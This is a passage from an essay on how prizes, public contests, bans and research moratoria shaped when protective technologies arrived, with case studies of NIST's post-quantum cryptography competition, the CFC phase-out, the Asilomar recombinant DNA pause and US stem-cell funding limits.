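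A funder can also try to avoid paying for inventions that would have appeared anyway. For many years, London's Society of Arts refused to reward patented inventions because it argued that patents already encouraged them. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of the Society's prizes, finds that people with commercially valuable inventions usually chose patents instead. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to encourage invention in general, but it may be an advantage for protective technologies, which often have small markets. The Society gave an award for a lifeboat, for example, and offered a prize for a way to clean chimneys without sending children up them. Works in Progress credits the winning device, by George Smart, with making many later child labour laws possible. If so, this substitute technology had to be available before a ban was practical, but nobody has shown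 how much later it would have appeared without the prize.

### Which came first

The two technologies for finding longitude, the sea clock (or chronometer) and the lunar method, both came into working use around 1760. The lunar method probably came into wide use first, because the *Nautical Almanac* was available from 1767, while chronometers remained very expensive until clockmakers simplified them around the start of the 1800s. That lead of more than 30 years did not prevent ships from adopting chronometers.

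The prize probably didn't create that order. Mayer would likely have produced his tables without it, whereas Harrison might never have finished his chronometer without the Board's money. If so, the Board shortened the lunar method's lead by funding the chronometer. But it also paid for the *Almanac*, which helped sailors use the lunar method. Its clearest effect was to make both methods available sooner.

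DARPA named no rival technology for its driverless-vehicle races, so they mainly bear on how fast a technology arrives rather than in what order, and no one has measured how many years they saved. The closest rival was the military drone. By 2006, DARPA was describing uncrewed aircraft as essential to the armed forces and hoping that ground vehicles would become as widely accepted. Drones are now routine on the battlefield, according to R&D World, while the best-known driverless ground vehicles are taxis. The prizes may have narrowed the drones' lead, but they did not reverse it.

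## The public competition for quantum-resistant encryption

In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US government's civilian encryption standards, asked cryptographers for methods that could withstand attacks by a large quantum computer. Unlike DARPA's races, this contest was meant to get a defensive technology into use before a specific rival technology arrived. No quantum computer of that size exists yet, but the new standards became urgent in December 2026 because AI models had found weaknesses in the encryption those standards were designed to replace.

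### How a quantum computer would break encryption

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met exchange secrets. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which unlocks it. In RSA, one of the two common kinds, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key. A small example uses 33, or 3 × 11. To lock the number 4, the sender cubes it, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Only someone who knows the factors 3 and 11 can work out that the power should be seven. Real keys use numbers about 600 digits long. The same mathematics produces digital signatures, which the owner makes with the private key and anyone can check with the public one.

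In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could quickly find the prime factors of an encryption key by looking for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 10 by 33 leaves remainders of 10, 1, 10, 1 and so on, repeating every two steps. The remainder halfway through the pattern is 10, and the numbers on either side of it, 9 and 11, share the factors 3 and 11 with 33. For a real key the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to follow, but a quantum computer could find its length without going through every step. A version of the same algorithm breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other common kind.

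Spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have such a machine. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, says that adversaries are already doing this, in an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to a simple rule. Some secrets will leak if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until the attack works.

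Suppose medical records must stay secret for 25 years, hospitals need 10 years to switch to quantum-resistant encryption, and a quantum computer able to break today's encryption is 20 years away. Records sent today would become readable five years too soon, and those sent just before the switch would become readable 15 years too soon. Quantum-resistant encryption therefore has to be in use before the attack is possible, by at least as long as the data must stay secret. Signatures are less urgent because nobody can forge one until the attack works.

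### Choosing a cipher by attacking it

Finishing a course shows that a driverless car works, but users can't tell a sound cipher from one that an enemy has secretly broken. Designers can often prove that breaking their system would require solving a particular mathematical problem, but they can't prove that the problem is hard enough. The best available evidence is that many capable people have tried to solve it and failed, so NIST published the entries and invited everyone to attack them. It offered no prize money, but academics could publish successful attacks, and every team had a reason to look for flaws in its rivals' designs.

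Openness also helped with trust. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recalls that Edward Snowden's leaks had revealed NSA efforts to put backdoors into standards. The US government had limited exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but it now accepted entries from any country, and European researchers designed much of what it chose.

| Date | Step | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST publishes the call | none yet |
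| December 2017 | First round begins | 69 accepted, of 82 submitted |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | NIST announces its choices | 4 chosen, 4 kept for further study |
| August 2024 | NIST issues the first standards | 3 standards |
| March 2025 | NIST adds a backup for encryption | 1 more chosen |

Cryptographers broke several entries within weeks of publication. The two best-known failures came later, in 2022. Rainbow was a finalist for digital signatures until Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM in Zurich, showed that a laptop could recover a key for its smallest version in a weekend. SIKE, an encryption method with attractively small keys, had just advanced to the fourth round when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven used a theorem from 1997 to break its smallest version in about an hour on a single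 processor core.

Both designs had survived more than four years of public study. The attacks came before NIST had made either a standard, which is a strong argument for a slow and open process. But they also show that several years without a successful attack do not prove that a design is safe. Public testing reveals only the attacks that people publish, so an agency that broke a candidate in secret could let it win. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses announced in December 2026, and only people with access to classified information can answer.

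Attackers of this kind can at least prove their claims easily. Cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), points out that when an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverer can send the code to anyone who wants to check that it recovers keys. Green was discussing HAWK, a candidate in a further NIST contest for signatures. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one of the company's AI models had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The discovery did no harm, because no product in use depended on HAWK, and it removed the design from serious consideration, at least in its existing form.

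Two of the three standards NIST published in August 2024, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, use mathematical grids called lattices. Breaking them amounts to solving equations with hundreds of unknowns, where each equation's result is off by a small random error. Without the errors, the equations would be easy to solve, but the usual methods magnify the errors until they hide the solution. NIST also wanted designs that would stay secure if someone broke the lattice-based ones. The third standard, SLH-DSA, makes signatures from hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. HQC, which NIST chose as a backup in 2025, hides messages using error-correcting codes.

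### From the standard to wide use

Some companies began using the winning encryption method before it became a standard. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, switched on post-quantum encryption for all its customers' sites in 2022 (Cloudflare, 2026). A connection uses it only if the visitor's browser also supports it. The share of human traffic to Cloudflare that used it rose from 29% at the start of 2025, according to InfoQ (2025), to 52% by the end of that year, according to Cloudflare. It passed 65% by April 2026 and had reached 73% by December, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

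That growth was quick because a few browser makers can update hundreds of millions of devices at once. But the figures cover only Cloudflare's network, and only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that Cloudflare often makes a second connection to the website's own server, which may still use an older method. The new encryption also protects only the keys used to scramble a conversation, while websites still prove their identity with certificates signed using older methods. Someone who could break those signatures could pose as a bank even to a visitor with a fully updated browser.

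Most of these connections are hybrids, which combine an elliptic-curve method with ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both. Red Sift reports that the NSA dislikes hybrids, while most of the technical community seems to prefer them because the new methods have had less testing.

Governments expected the whole switch to quantum-resistant encryption to take another decade. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan in October 2026. The table combines the plan's dates, as given in EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), with two other American deadlines.

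| Who | What must happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of national security systems | Meet the first deadline in the NSA's own plan | 1 January 2027 |
| Federal agencies | Use the new methods to set up encryption keys | 2030 |
| Federal contractors | Comply with the new standards | end of 2030 |
| Federal agencies | Use the new signatures | 2031 |
| Everyone who follows NIST's standards | Stop using the old public-key methods | after 2035 |

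*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) is the source for the NSA's date. The date for contractors comes from an executive order of June 2026, which Cloudflare describes. Events made NIST's timetable out of date in less than six weeks.

### December 2026

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their switch at once. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery the next day and also saw no immediate threat. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always been present in the underlying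 mathematics. They do not affect NIST's new standards, which rest on different mathematics.

The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Tsai quotes the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from the NSA's guidance that the most common elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap. Valsorda also inferred that the attack works on ordinary computers, because the announcements did not mention any great advance in quantum machines. Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one widely used curve was broken. However, cryptographers may call a cipher broken long before anyone can use the attack to read messages.

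If Valsorda is right, a defence built against quantum computers is now needed against ordinary ones. Having it ready was partly luck, since no one designed the competition with AI in mind. But NIST had asked for security against both kinds of computer, and a method that doesn't depend on factoring or elliptic curves is safe from any attack on them, whoever finds it. In a hybrid connection, ML-KEM would still protect the conversation even if the elliptic-curve half failed.

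Lattices had come under attack too. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, gives its running time as roughly

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where n is the size of each structured block of the lattice, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is a quantity that grows as a power of k. The standards fix n at 256 and increase k for greater security. If the exponent were just log₂ n, the attack would take 256⁸, or about 18 billion billion steps, a number that today's largest ordinary computers can handle. The factor that depends on k makes the real cost enormous. According to CIRG, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the smallest versions require, so the older attacks remain cheaper.

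CIRG expects other researchers to improve the attack soon. Anthropic said it had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). The attack exploits the regular structure that makes these lattices efficient. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, which need larger keys. CIRG recommends that everyone continue switching, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources, but it also wants systems that can change ciphers quickly, hybrids, and more standards based on different mathematics. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

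Several companies brought their deadlines forward. Cloudflare (2026) moved its full switch from 2029 to 2027, and GeekRadar reports that the company aims to be ready to issue new certificates by the end of March. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027. According to Soghoian, NIST is preparing a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

### How far ahead the defence was

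The competition did not change the order of invention. In 1978, sixteen years before Shor's algorithm, Robert McEliece published an encryption method that still resists quantum attack. NIST could influence when such methods became standard and came into wide use, and so whether that happened before anyone had a practical way to break the old methods. So far nobody has announced one.

| Rival | Lead of the standards (August 2024) | Lead of wide use |
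|---|---|---|
| Large quantum computer, if one arrives in 2029 | about five years | about three and a half years for encryption; unknown for certificates |
| Weaknesses announced in December 2026 | two years and four months | about one year for encryption; none for certificates |

Wide use here means more than half of human traffic to Cloudflare. The 2029 date is early, but an IBM executive has called it possible, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*. The AI companies made their discoveries some time before announcing them, so the leads in the second row would be slightly shorter if measured from discovery, though they will be longer if measured to a working attack. In both rows, messages that spies copied before the switch remain unprotected.

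Without the competition, the standards would probably have arrived too late for December 2026. NIST took seven years and eight months from its call to its first standards. If it had started three years later and worked at the same speed, they would have appeared in August 2027. Others might have moved faster. Google tested a lattice method in its Chrome browser in 2016, and OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, adopted one by default in April 2022. But the OpenSSH method was an entry in NIST's competition, and a company choosing alone in early 2022 might easily have picked SIKE. No country can serve as a comparison, because browsers and websites around the world need to use the same methods. The evidence that NIST changed the order is fairly good for the AI discoveries but weaker for quantum computers, since the new encryption might have been ready before them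 even without the competition.

The competition sped up the development of quantum-resistant encryption but did not slow the development of quantum computers, which the US government was also funding. In 2018 Congress authorised more than $1.2 billion for quantum research over five years. Progress on quantum computers led Cloudflare to move its target to 2029 in April 2026, and AI later shortened the time again. Soghoian warns that replacing encryption in a hurry could take important systems down.

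## The ban on CFCs and the search for substitutes

NIST was trying to get a defence into use before a danger arrived, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in refrigerators and spray cans around the world when chemists realised what they did to the atmosphere. Governments first limited CFCs and then banned them, and companies were soon selling substitutes. People still disagree about whether the limits led companies to develop the substitutes, or whether governments could agree on limits only because the substitutes already existed. Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans did already exist, but there is fairly good evidence that the limits came before the substitutes used in refrigeration and air conditioning.

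### From the first warning to the phase-outs

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are stable, do not burn and are barely toxic, so from 1928 manufacturers used them in refrigerators in place of gases that could poison people or catch fire. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, foam and spray cans, and to clean electronics.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs last long enough to drift to the stratosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. Because chlorine is a catalyst, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

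American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that production fell by nearly 95%. The change cost little because companies could already sell pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, but industry resisted them, the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and scientists lowered their estimates of future ozone loss.

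In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to cut CFCs by 50% by 1998 and gave developing countries ten more years. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban products made with the chemicals, so a company gained little by moving its factory abroad. The members agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they sped up the phase-outs and added more chemicals to the treaty.

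### Did the substitutes already exist?

Chemists knew where to look for a replacement, because the best candidates would resemble CFCs but contain less chlorine. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which harms the ozone layer much less because most of it breaks down lower in the atmosphere. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Patents on chemicals in these two families, HCFCs and HFCs, go back to the 1930s.

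Many accounts conclude that governments had an easy task. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) attributes the treaty's success partly to the fact that the few companies making CFCs also had substitutes. Sunstein writes that American industry began to accept controls in 1986, "apparently" because it had made significant progress on safe alternatives, though he adds in a footnote that the treaty may also have pushed technology forward. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the treaty had done far more to advance technology. He wrote in a book about the talks that it was "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible", and later told the Senate that it had unleashed a "technological revolution" (Benedick 2005).

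The historian Edward Parson sides with Benedick in a reply printed in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). DuPont, the largest CFC producer, reported in 1979 that several substitutes were possible in principle, but each had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and needed ten years of research. When the threat of regulation faded, DuPont and its competitors stopped working on them. DuPont gave the same assessment at an EPA workshop in 1986, having done no more research. Parson dates the important advances from early 1988, after governments had agreed to the 50% cut.

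Parson traces the rival story, that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. James Maxwell, who co-wrote that article, later gave a more moderate account in *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). According to that paper, DuPont had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The companies expected the replacements to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs remained legal.

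*The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) makes the best case that governments could have acted earlier. It models a world that began replacing CFCs in 1975 and finds that the ozone layer would have recovered about 20 years sooner. HCFC-22 was already in production in the 1970s, and companies had developed and tested HFC-134a, later the main refrigerant for car air conditioners, though nobody sold it until after the treaty. But several of the methods in the paper's scenario date from around the time of the treaty. In January 1988, AT&T announced a cleaning fluid made from plant oils, after a year of research in anticipation of the treaty, and in December 1989 German manufacturers announced a way to halve the CFC-12 in insulating foam. These examples show how quickly companies could find alternatives once they had a reason to look, which is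 close to Benedick's point.

### Patents before and after the treaty

Benedick supported his claim with little more than press reports. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, made the first attempt to test it with data. She listed 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, 12 of them from a 1988 industry study. She then searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every known name of each molecule, including 39 other names for HCFC-22.

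For comparison, she used hazardous air pollutants, a group of industrial chemicals that includes benzene and formaldehyde. They have similar uses but no connection with ozone. She chose the 28 whose patent counts followed the most similar trend before 1987, and used software that sorts documents by topic to adjust for differences in how the chemicals were used.

Before the Montreal Protocol, the average CFC substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents a year. According to a difference-in-differences estimate, the treaty added about 21 patents a year per substitute between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400%. Scientific articles rose by more than 500%, from about two a year per substitute.

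These figures count some documents several times, because about 40% of the patents mention more than one molecule. Dugoua also treated the 14 substitutes as one group, counting each document once, and compared the group with a weighted mix of other chemicals, a method called synthetic control. An equal mix of one chemical with 40 patents a year and another with 80, for example, would have 60. She chose the weights so that the mix matched the substitutes as closely as possible up to 1985, then measured how far the two diverged. This method gave 84 extra patents a year, an increase of about 135%, and 49 extra articles, an increase of about 177%. These smaller estimates are safer, but they still mean that research more than doubled.

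The increase in patents became statistically clear in 1989 and the increase in articles in 1990, two to three years after the treaty. New research would probably take about that long to reach a patent office or a journal, but companies might also have been withholding finished inventions. Dugoua tested this by counting patents month by month. If companies had been withholding substitutes, patents should have jumped in the last months of 1987, because the treaty had created the prospect of a market and each company would have wanted to patent before its competitors. Instead, patents rose gradually. DuPont and another American producer, Allied, applied within weeks of the treaty for a few patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some techniques, but most of their patents came from 1989 onwards.

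Public alarm about the ozone hole may also have caused the rise in patents. If companies were responding to worried shoppers, patents should have risen mainly for chemicals in household products. Dugoua used applications to the EPA to identify six substitutes with only industrial uses, such as large chillers and precision cleaning. Patents rose sharply for almost all of these too.

This test makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation, but it cannot separate the treaty from other government action. The same scientific findings that alarmed the public also made strict American regulation more likely, and DuPont officials already expected it in 1986. Dugoua's estimates cover everything from 1987 onward, including the later amendments and the national laws that implemented them. They are good evidence that limits on CFCs increased research, but weaker evidence that an international treaty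 was necessary.

The 14 molecules were also only part of what replaced CFCs. By 2017, about 15% of the uses of ozone-destroying chemicals had switched to fluorinated substitutes, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). For the rest, users had changed to a different technology, contained and reused the chemicals, or done without. Electronics companies, for example, began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or found ways to make boards that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement.

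### How a modest limit led to a ban

The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that many countries join an environmental treaty only when complying is cheap, and that in those cases they would have done much the same without it. The Montreal Protocol became the standard example of this. Dugoua replies that each round of cuts led to research that made the next round cheaper.

Suppose governments will accept any cut that costs up to $4 for each kilogram of CFCs avoided. Recycling and other simple measures can remove half of all CFCs for $2 a kilogram, but removing the rest would cost $6 a kilogram. Governments agree to a 50% cut. Companies now know that CFCs will become scarce, so they invest in substitutes and bring the cost of removing the other half down to $3.50 a kilogram. Governments will then accept a full ban, which they would have rejected at the start.

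The real limits and the development of substitutes followed this pattern fairly closely.

| Year | Limits on CFCs | Work on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | Proposed American limits fail | Producers stop their research |
| 1986 | Treaty talks become serious | DuPont restarts its research |
| 1987 | 50% cut by 1998 | No proven replacement for most refrigeration |
| 1988 | DuPont promises to stop making CFCs | DuPont spends over $30 million; industry expects HFC-134a in 1993 at the earliest |
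| 1990 | End of production by 2000 | DuPont plans to sell HFC-134a by the end of the year |
| 1992 | Earlier phase-outs | Patents on the 14 molecules still rising |

The spending and production dates come from Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

Even a modest limit could have this effect because companies expected governments to enforce it. In 1987 a team of experts working with the EPA estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for about $1.50 a kilogram. For a refrigerator holding 200 grams, or 30 cents' worth, of CFC, a substitute at five times the price would add $1.20. That hardly matters to someone buying a refrigerator, but a manufacturer has no reason to pay it if competitors can go on using CFCs. The chemical producers stood to gain from a rule that applied to all of them, because CFCs had become a low-profit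 business, while the substitutes were harder to make and would face less competition. DuPont had also seen what happened when only some countries acted, since American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market through the American aerosol ban.

Falkner objects that this account gives governments too much credit. Negotiators relied on chemical companies to tell them what was feasible, and positions in the talks tended to follow company strategies. ICI moved quickly into HFCs, and European governments, apart from France, later argued for early limits on HCFCs. DuPont was investing in both HFCs and HCFCs, and the United States was more cautious about such limits. Companies therefore helped shape the rules, which still fits the idea that limits and research drove each other forward. Their influence also helps explain why the first substitutes were chemicals that existing producers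 could make and sell.

### Substitutes that warm the climate

HFCs do almost no damage to ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Maxwell and Briscoe report that some car industry executives were already worried about HFC-134a in the 1990s. Falkner writes that officials and companies in North America and Europe were so keen to get similar chemicals onto the market that they largely ignored warnings about future restrictions on HCFCs and HFCs. The treaty had set limits according to how much a chemical damaged ozone, so a substitute could comply and still warm the climate.

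The treaty's members have since restricted the substitutes too. They added HCFCs to the treaty in 1992, and Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* gives 2030 as the date for eliminating them. In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs because they warm the climate. Even so, the first replacements were usually better than CFCs for the climate as well as for the ozone layer. Over a century, a kilogram of CFC-12 causes about 10,300 times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, compared with 1,780 times for HCFC-22.

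### Overtaking an established product

CFCs came into commercial use about sixty years before HFC-134a, and no later policy could reverse that order. Chemists had known of the substitute molecules for decades before the treaty, but the treaty made them available as usable products sooner. It also brought them into wide use before CFCs had done most of the damage they could have done. The Antarctic ozone hole had already opened, but ozone loss over the world as a whole has stayed at about 5% or less.

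The years from 1980 to 1986 are the best guide to what would have happened without limits. Companies had the same list of molecules and the same laboratories, but no prospect of regulation, and they did almost nothing. Substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so it is hard to see what besides regulation would have changed their minds. The United States might well have acted alone, because the EPA expected the savings from fewer skin cancers to justify even a purely American ban. Such a ban could have produced many of the same substitutes for a smaller market, but it would have protected much less ozone. The EPA projected that the world would lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 with no controls, 49% if only the United States complied, and 1.2% under the treaty. The 49% figure may be too high, since other countries could have bought the American substitutes once they became cheaper.

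Later models suggest that the worst ozone losses would have come around the middle of this century, roughly half a century after the substitutes arrived. A lead that long was necessary because many CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years or more. In the model of Willi and colleagues, even a phase-out beginning in 1975 would not have prevented the ozone hole.

The limits also sped up research on substitutes without obviously reducing research elsewhere. Three-quarters of the organisations that patented the substitutes had never patented anything on the comparison chemicals, so the increase probably didn't come simply from shifting research from those chemicals to substitutes. As with renewable energy in Europe, much of the increase came from newcomers. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had not done so before, and these newcomers filed 43% of the patents.

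The ban displaced an established technology, which years of generous research funding for the breeder reactor had failed to do. CFCs were an easier target, because they were a small part of the cost of the products that used them and their manufacturers could also profit from replacing them. But the ban also removed the option of staying with the old product, which research funding cannot do.

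## Moratoria on recombinant DNA and limits on stem-cell funding

Biologists and governments have also tried to halt research before anyone had a product to defend, whereas the limits on CFCs applied to a product that companies had sold for decades. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until they had a safer way to do them, and this probably did bring about a protective technology before gene splicing was widely used. In 2001 the US government limited its funding for research on stem cells from human embryos. Some people credit that limit with hastening a substitute that needs no embryos, but the evidence is weak.

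### The experiment that Berg postponed

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA at a particular sequence and leave ends that stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. A researcher can use these enzymes to join a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

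In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack heard about the plan while teaching a course that one of Berg's students attended, and feared that the bacteria might give people cancer. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack and a colleague drafted a warning letter to two leading journals but never sent it. Pollack telephoned Berg, who consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

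Two years later the technique was much easier. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used a newly isolated enzyme to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that when Boyer described the enzyme at a conference in June 1973, somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy asked Berg for help.

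In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a one-page letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The group also asked colleagues to think carefully before splicing in ordinary animal DNA, but did not ask them to defer that work. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. The deferral was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or had found a way to keep the new molecules from spreading.

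### Safer bacteria as a condition

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. The summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most of the work should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from laboratory coats to air locks and compulsory showers. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, together with vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry the gene) that could not move into other hosts. Berg and colleagues expected these biological barriers to contribute most to safety. Bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory remain harmless there even if a technician forgets to put on gloves.

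| Source of the spliced DNA | Main conditions set at Asilomar |
|---|---|
| Bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Ordinary precautions of a clinical laboratory |
| Cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms | Limited access and the safest host and vector available |
| Mammals, birds and most animal-virus DNA | Filtered, low-pressure laboratory, and a host and vector shown to grow poorly outside it |
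| Highly dangerous microbes, or genes for toxins | Do not attempt yet |

The requirement in the third row turned the pause into a change of order, because anyone who wanted to copy a mammalian gene now needed a weakened host first. This gave the most ambitious laboratories a strong reason to want one. At the conference, the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed a mutant *E. coli* that would quickly self-destruct if it escaped, and volunteered to make it, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*. He first applied for a patent on his modified bacteria in September 1976, as his *Modified Microorganisms and Method of Preparing and Using Same* records.

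The complete pause lasted seven months. On the day the conference ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the draft statement as interim rules for research the NIH funded. Formal guidelines followed in June 1976. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, knew of no breach of the voluntary pause but describes a breach of the guidelines that followed.

Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a German researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene in bacteria. It was the first mammalian gene cloned this way. Ullrich had used a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified, a distinction he apparently did not understand when he started. He destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work with a second plasmid after the director certified that one on 18 April. The first plasmid was the safer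 of the two, but it was not certified until July. The guidelines therefore put certified containment before the official cloning of the first mammalian gene, but they also delayed the use of better containment by several months.

### What the pause left out

Berg chose the participants at Asilomar, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during the dispute that followed, notes that many people in the field had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they file nothing until the meeting ended. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety, excluding biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Critics have complained about these exclusions ever since. In 1980 the general secretaries of three major American religious organisations wrote to President Carter that no government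 body was addressing the fundamental ethical questions "in a major way".

Scientists' agreement also did not settle who had the right to decide. Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills. Congress was too divided to pass any, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson writes that the recriminations lasted half a decade.

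Other critics thought the precautions were excessive. The National Library of Medicine reports that Curtiss himself came to regard experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* as harmless and asked the NIH to relax its rules. The NIH did so as evidence accumulated. The weakened bacteria may have protected people from very little, though nobody could have known that in 1974.

The splicing of genes from animals and viruses was invented in 1973, but biological containment arrived before splicing was in wide use. Without the pause, splicing would almost certainly have come into wide use before containment. Several groups were already planning splicing experiments in 1974, and Curtiss proposed his strain in response to the problem the pause had raised. No country can serve as a comparison, because the pause was international.

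Curtiss applied for his patent only about five months before Ullrich first cloned the insulin gene, but about six years before human insulin, the first drug made by spliced bacteria, went on sale in 1982. The pause delayed some experiments by seven months and others until certified hosts were ready. Nobody has estimated how much it slowed the field, but it probably slowed it only modestly, because researchers could continue with most other gene splicing.

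The pause was also unusually easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on public grants, and everyone expected to start again soon. Sandberg observes that bans affect research more than they affect finished technologies, because researchers usually work openly and want funding and prestige.

### The American limit on stem-cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, with money from the company Geron. He could not use federal funds because obtaining these cells destroys an embryo, and Congress had barred federal funding for research that did so.

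On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced a compromise under which federal grants could pay for research on existing embryonic stem-cell lines (populations of cells each grown from one embryo), but not for creating or studying new ones. The policy did not limit private or state funding. It opened the first clear route to federal funding for this research, so it was restrictive mainly compared with what scientists had expected. But most of the existing lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them poorly suited to treatments. Scientists who used both federal money and ineligible lines had to run two separate laboratories.

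To measure the effect, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and counted how often later papers cited them. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, both were exciting, and the policy affected only one. The comparison works roughly like this:

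relative US output = (US growth ÷ foreign growth in stem cells) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth in RNA interference)

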